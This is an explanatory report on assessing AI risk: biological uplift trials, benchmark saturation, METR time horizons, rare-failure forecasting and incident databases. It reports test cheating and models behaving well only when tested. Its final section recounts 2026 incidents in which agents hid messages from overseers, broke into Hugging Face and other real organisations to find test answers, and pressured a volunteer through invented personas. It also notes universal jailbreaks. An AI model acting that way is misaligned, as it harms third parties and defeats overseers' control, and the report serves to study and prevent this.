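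Other researchers doubt that tacit knowledge was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which its researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, so inexperience and bad advice together were still a serious obstacle in 2025.

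AISI reports that beginners in its own studies completed hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures for this. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier AI use and success at growing cells. The evidence from transcripts is also indirect, because it shows that advice has improved but not that beginners now finish more experiments. Only a new laboratory trial could establish that, and such trials are slow. The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February.

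Developers need answers sooner, so they also run smaller trials without laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which a beginner planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection says the study was not statistically significant and did not test laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work. Because the study compared Beam only with a rival, it also cannot show whether both models are dangerous.

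### When a test becomes too easy

Testers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models answer almost all of its questions correctly. Suppose one model gets 97 out of 100 right and its successor gets 99. The new model may make only a third as many mistakes, but a difference of two questions could easily be luck. A few badly written questions can also prevent a perfect score.

By 2026 the strongest models had nearly saturated BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. When models get this close to saturating a test, researchers write harder or more realistic ones. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks using raw laboratory data. Earlier benchmarks often used clean charts and images chosen for scientific papers, and OpenAI thought these benchmarks might miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

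A test can lose much of its value for safety well before models reach full marks. Developers often use human experts' scores as the pass mark for a bottleneck test, on the theory that a model well below expert level can't make up for a beginner's ignorance. The latest models score 55 to 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, while experts averaged only 22 per cent. The models still have plenty of room to improve, so the test can show which is better, but it can no longer support the claim that they lack expert knowledge.

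Uplift trials have a similar problem, because their tasks can be too easy or too hard to show whether AI helps. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy, because people without AI could mostly complete it, which left little room for a model to help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the core tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed. A trial is most informative when few people succeed without AI but many could succeed with enough help, and researchers have to guess the right difficulty before they start.

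### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would cover only one part of a risk estimate, because risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how many of them get useful help from the model. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a trial shows that an AI model doubles that chance. If all ten use the model, there will be one extra successful attack every 100 years on average. With the same trial result, there will be one extra every 1,000 years if safeguards prevent nine of the ten from getting useful help, but one extra every 20 years if the model makes an attack look so much easier that 30 people try, all with its help.

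Assessors therefore need to know who the attackers are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a person acting alone may gain information but still lack the skill to use it, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment. Insiders may already be able to bypass a laboratory's security checks, so safeguards on the model do less to stop them. A state programme is already capable, so it might gain little in relative terms, but that small gain could matter more in absolute terms. The laboratory trials described here tested beginners, so their results can't be applied to more capable groups.

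Participants in a laboratory trial receive equipment, materials and a clear goal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this removes obstacles that real attackers would face. A trial may therefore overstate how often attackers would succeed, even if it correctly measures the effect of AI on laboratory work.

Safeguards can reduce the number of people who get harmful help from a model, but assessors have to test how hard they are to bypass. AISI found *universal jailbreaks*, methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested by December 2025. The expert time needed to find one varied widely, rising from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break may stop most beginners but still fail against a determined group.

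Finally, a capability test does not measure how many people an attack would harm. Analysts need models like Righetti's or expert judgement to estimate that. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in experiments, which the newest models had roughly done by May 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The fivefold increase is the specialists' judgement, and no benchmark or laboratory trial has measured it.

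## How well can dangerous capabilities and harms be forecast?

Capability tests measure models that already exist, but developers and governments also have to plan ahead. They might want to forecast what next year's models will be able to do, how often a new model will misbehave once millions of people use it, or how much harm AI will cause. These forecasts differ mainly in how soon anyone can check them. Testers measure most leading models soon after release, so capability forecasts can be checked quickly, and a developer can compare predicted misbehaviour with its records of real conversations. Checking a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe may take decades.

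### Scaling laws and sudden gains

A *scaling law* is a formula that links a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. The classic version predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next piece of a text:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from small models. If α were 0.05, ten times as much computation would reduce the loss above E by about 11 per cent (1 − 10^−0.05). A developer can therefore train several small models, fit the curve and predict the loss of a larger one before training it.

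Loss is a poor predictor of danger, however, because steady improvement at each step of a task can produce a sudden jump in success at the whole task. The earlier 20-step experiment succeeded 12 per cent of the time when each step worked 90 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step it would succeed only about 1 per cent of the time, but at 98 per cent it would succeed 67 per cent of the time. Tracking the success rate of each step would give some warning of this jump, which would barely show in the number of completed experiments until late.

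Scores can rise very fast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments but frontier models scored under 1 per cent, so forecasters had no upward trend to extend. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

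Forecasts of when AI will reach a distant level of capability are even more fragile. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a well-known 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much computation it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and how quickly developers were gaining computation. After allowing for better algorithms, she arrived at a date in the 2050s. Most of her premises have held up, but the date now looks about twenty years too late.

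A modest error in a growth rate can cause a miss of that size. If developers needed a trillion times more effective computation, reaching it would take about 30 years if it grew 2.5-fold a year, but about 15 if it grew sixfold.

Benchmark scores are easier to predict once testers have run a few benchmarks on the finished model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates a new model's missing scores from the pattern of scores among older models. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 12 percentage points with one known score, 7 with five and 4 with ten. For GPT-4.1, the errors were about 7, 3 and 2 points. This method could save testers money, but it can't give warning before training because it needs scores from the finished model.

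### Time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capabilities is the growth of the *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task an AI agent can complete at a stated success rate. The length is how long a human expert needs, and the agent itself is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that can be written as

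P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks as long as its 50 per cent horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

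*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

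Forecasts depend heavily on which trend is used. With a starting horizon of 40 hours, the seven-month doubling time predicts about 130 hours after one year and about 430 after two, while the 3.6-month doubling time predicts about 400 and 4,100.

METR has also been running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even an enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

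In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. This helps with saturation, but the lengths of the longest tasks are estimates, so the scale is less certain towards the top.

Cheating also makes time horizons hard to estimate. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

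### Does the trend apply to real work?

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do outside a benchmark. The argument uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. Agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

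Part of the gap comes from METR's use of human testers who are new to each project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which could explain a tenfold gap but not a 33-fold one. Real tasks are also messier, with unclear instructions and no automatic way to check the result.

Still, success on real work has been rising. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing software for running finished models (25 per cent).

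The benchmark trend is therefore more relevant to some threats than to others. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish projects worth days or weeks of expert work when progress was easy to check, as it is in the search for software flaws. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. An attacker can quickly test whether a break-in method works, so this part of an attack resembles a benchmark, unlike staying hidden from an alert security team for months.

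Models also did badly on METR's newest tests of judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Finally, a trend can change because AI helps to build the next AI. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this figure very uncertain.

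The finding surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems speeding up their own development), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot judge the estimate for themselves.

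### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A coding agent that completes 10,000 test sessions without deleting a database could still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*, which also gave the earlier limit on unlisted disasters.

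The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the agent fails in fewer than about 3 sessions in 10,000. At that rate, ten million sessions would produce about 3,000 deleted databases. To show with the same confidence that ten million sessions would produce fewer than one deletion on average, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and someone notices every failure. If the checking software misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

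Testers can learn more from each question by asking it repeatedly, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers allowed its word choice to vary and made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

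Asking every question 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected its answers, and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it:

P(harm) = average of [ h(x) × p(x) / q(x) ]

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that answer from the original and unsafe versions. Suppose a fifth of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original's rate is then 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched estimates from simple repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

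Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with the variety of requests by extrapolating from the worst ones. For each request in a small sample, they measure the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. In a larger sample, the most dangerous request will probably be more dangerous. They found that this increase often follows a regular pattern:

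−log Q(n) ≈ k × n^(−b)

where Q(n) is the probability of harm for the worst request expected among n, and k and b are constants that they fit to the ten worst requests in the sample. An illustrative forecast might look like this:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one produces harm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
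| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The power of ten, or number of zeros, falls by a third between the measured rows, from six to four. The forecast assumes that it will keep falling by a third with every tenfold increase in requests.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 per cent across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than that. Underestimates give developers false reassurance. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

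Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of information. There, the method correctly predicted in three-quarters of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that real users send the same mix of requests as the testers. Attackers who learn from each refusal would break that assumption. It also assumes that the extremes follow the pattern of the ten worst requests in a small sample. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the sample, while widely used models handle billions of requests a day.

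### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI has tested a more direct method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its final reply from each and had a new model write another. They used the share of new replies that showed a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast. After release, they compared it with the rate of that misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations.

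The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. The simulation was right 92 per cent of the time on the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts also covered, compared with 54 per cent for those prompts.

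Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of them barely changed. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

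The simulation also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason. A detector classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

The method is still poor at predicting very rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it. New tools could also allow failures that could not have happened in earlier conversations.

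Developers may worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen. A classic estimate, developed by the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the failures that have appeared exactly once:

P(new kind of failure in the next session) ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of sessions. If 2,000 sessions revealed ten such kinds, the chance that the next session would reveal a new one is about 0.5 per cent. Many one-off failures suggest that more are waiting.

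A developer who recalculates the chance of a new failure after every session may stop testing during a lucky streak and so underestimate it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions, this limit was tighter than those from the simple alternatives. The method quantifies part of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but it covers only how often new failures would appear, not how serious they would be, so a remaining 0.1 per cent chance could be of a harmless formatting mistake or a wiped database.

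### How accurate are human forecasters?

Researchers often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a 10 per cent forecast scores 0.81 and a 60 per cent forecast scores 0.16. Saying 50 per cent always scores 0.25. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

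In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate.

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that it would happen by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). On this question alone, the two groups' Brier scores would be about 0.95 and 0.84.

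The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them to predict the 80 per cent time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported an 80 per cent time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

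In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by himself and others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the comparisons are striking:

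| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
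| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He traces many of his errors to early 2025, when he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he chose forecasts halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also thinks he misread low scores. Benchmark scores often follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

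The review is good evidence of a shared bias in this period, but it contains fewer independent tests than the table suggests. Faster progress in reasoning would raise scores in both maths and programming, and probably revenue too, so one surprise can make several forecasts wrong. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss.

Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The clearest miss was on Cybench, the set of security puzzles that SaferAI uses as a risk indicator. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low, so assessors who relied on it would have underestimated the ability most relevant to cyberattacks.

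AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes systems that break a question into parts, search for recent information and combine the answers of several models. Such systems could update hundreds of forecasts a day, but they have no more past AI catastrophes to learn from than human forecasters do.

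### From benchmarks to catastrophes

Predicting benchmark scores or revenue mostly means judging how long a visible trend will last, and the prediction can be checked within a year or two. A catastrophe also depends on who wants to cause harm, how well others defend themselves, and luck. Forecasters can be wrong about capabilities but right about their effects. For example, Todd and most others underestimated AI's progress in mathematics but correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

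The Brier score is also nearly useless for comparing forecasts of very rare events. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one person thinks the danger is ten times as great.

Waiting for more evidence does little to show whether a forecast of a rare harm is right. In FRI's biological-risk survey, described earlier, specialists' estimate of the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent with more capable AI. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 per cent at the lower rate and 86 per cent at the higher one. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, even though the yearly risk differs fivefold.

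People with similar forecasting records can disagree widely about such risks. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups were equally accurate on short-term questions, so their records don't show which estimate is closer to the truth. The 272 experts who rated AI risks in 2025 were also sharply divided over misalignment.

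Experts are just as divided about the speed of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Neither is visible when only the median forecast is reported. In FRI's 2026 survey, for example, the median expert gave 2050 as the midpoint of their forecast for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, with a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it would come after 2065.

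The answer to that question is harder to interpret because FRI asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so each person had to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. The comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP* show that critics had earlier found an error in how it presented the answers to another question about panellists' views, and that FRI corrected its report.

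The two sides still disagree despite new data. In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that, by simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away. He relied mainly on how fast Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks. Naam argued the same month that real-world abilities were growing far more slowly than such forecasts assumed, based mainly on how often agents finished real tasks at OpenAI and Google.

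Conditional questions can at least show whether people disagree about how likely AI is to reach a given level of ability or about what would happen if it did. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with FRI in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted what would happen if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability in AI research. Only the forecasts of ability are likely to be checked soon.

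## What do incidents and near misses reveal?

Forecasts of rare disasters can take decades to check, so assessors also study what has already gone wrong. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, such as the coding agent deleting the live order database and halting sales for an afternoon. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the agent sending the deletion command but an expired password blocking it. A *hazard report* warns of a danger before anything has happened. An engineer could file one after noticing that the agent has passwords it doesn't need.

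Near misses are useful because they show how far an accident can get before luck or a last safeguard stops it. They are also the easiest events for a company to keep quiet about, because nobody outside it has been harmed.

### Two ways to keep count

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, collects what it calls "harms or near harms". Anyone can submit a report, and its editors search the news for others. Each event gets a number, and the newest in mid-November 2026 was Incident 1828.

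The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a much larger list, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). In November 2026 the *AIM* page showed about 18,935 entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how software compiles them. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models discard the irrelevant events, label the rest as incidents or hazards, and then label each article separately. If the articles' labels differ, the event gets the most common one. Another model writes a summary and checks whether the event is already on the list. The same page gives the number of new entries as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

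The OECD defines a "hazard" as any event in which AI could plausibly lead to harm, which is far broader than a near miss. Hazards listed for 10 November included a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The OECD even listed a hazard for a risk report in which Anthropic raised some of its own ratings, under the title *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*. When Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes, the OECD counted this as an incident rather than a hazard, although the files turned out to be recoverable.

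The monitor can also count one event several times. It adds articles to an entry for only four days, and later articles are likely to start a new entry. Anthropic's security breaches of 2026 appear in one entry dated 10 August, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, and another dated 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*.

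### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The AI Incident Database is growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review by one of the database's editors, lists 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next two roundups list 108 and 109, and the one for May to July 2026 lists 148. The database added another 210 by mid-November, a rate of about 180 a quarter.

Some of that growth reflects where the editors looked. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed fake videos around an election there and then searched back through the local news. Another entry concerns a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters like the one in Kosovo as a measure of how often harm occurs.

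The number of entries depends on at least three things:

recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose people run one million agent sessions in one year and four million in the next, while recorded incidents rise from 100 to 200. The count has doubled, but the recorded rate has halved, from 100 per million sessions to 50. The rate matters to a customer deciding whether to trust an agent, but a regulator needs the total to decide how many investigators to hire.

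Whether the true rate rose or fell depends on the share of incidents recorded. If journalists and companies caught 10 per cent of incidents in the first year and 20 per cent in the second, there were 1,000 incidents in each year, and the rate fell to a quarter of what it had been. If they instead lost interest and caught only 4 per cent in the second year, there were 5,000 incidents that year, and the rate rose by a quarter.

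Nobody knows these shares for AI. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database relies on media reports and probably misses many incidents. Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the coverage into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share while others came and went or declined. Incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could simply mean journalists are writing more about AI.

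### The agent incidents of July and August 2026

The best-documented AI incidents so far happened while developers and a government institute were testing how well models could hack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

A longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the incident back to May. OpenAI had meant many of its agents to work separately and offline, but on 12 May one of them left a note for the others in a shared software store, and two weeks later another reached the internet. An internal team noticed such activity in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the store, and it stopped working. Security staff rebuilt it and allowed testing to resume, but the leaders of that response did not know the agents had been using it to exchange messages.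 The agents soon re-established contact, and on 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and told the public, without knowing whose model was responsible. The agents had carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. They took some private data, passwords and access keys, and used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models, but the company had to rebuild servers and replace its keys. When it asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an open-weight model instead.

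OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

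A few days later, the UK's AI Security Institute published a case of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

| Tester | First known unauthorised act | Discovery by the tester | Harm found |
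|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 May; break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July | Some signs in late May; full alarm on 19 July | Private data and access keys taken |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | Access keys taken; access gained to a database with several hundred rows of live data; harmful code run on 15 systems |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | None |

By these definitions, OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents and AISI had a near miss. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the agents had been active for three days by then. Anthropic took around three months to find its earliest case, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. A news search in June would have found none of these cases.

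Unlike incident databases, these cases include a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's six runs are about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's ten are about 1 in 12. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times as high, but that does not mean the models it tested were 2,000 times as dangerous. AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access and a hard task, and it counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

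Neither rate applies to ordinary customers. All three organisations tested the models without some of the safeguards used in public products, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

### Which judgements changed

When models were weaker, AISI decided that the benefits of open internet access outweighed the risk. It admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

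On 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think their targets were part of the exercise. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

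The later explanation fits the evidence better. In all four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 realized that the company was real but continued. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three cases. At AISI, nobody had told Mythos 5 that it was offline. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI still cannot say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

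Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so the incidents revealed more about the faults' consequences than about the models' tendencies. A model's cheating on a test can involve breaking into another company, which makes it more serious than it may first appear.

OpenAI's investigation also found that tasks the agents could not solve were a likely trigger. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not succeed and rarely gave up kept trying riskier methods. Testers can respond by checking that every task is solvable and by rewarding models for stopping when they cannot succeed.

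All three organisations had treated testing as a stage in which a dangerous model could do little damage because it had not been released. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning but did not use it in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the version in use in late August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

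### A signal from outside the laboratories

In November 2026 the police commissioner of Hyderabad, in India, warned banks and online platforms about a rise in attacks in which hackers used AI agents to exploit weaknesses. Such warnings are hard to classify. The summary in the OECD's monitor mentions significant financial fraud, but the software labelled the warning a hazard on the grounds that no harm had yet occurred.

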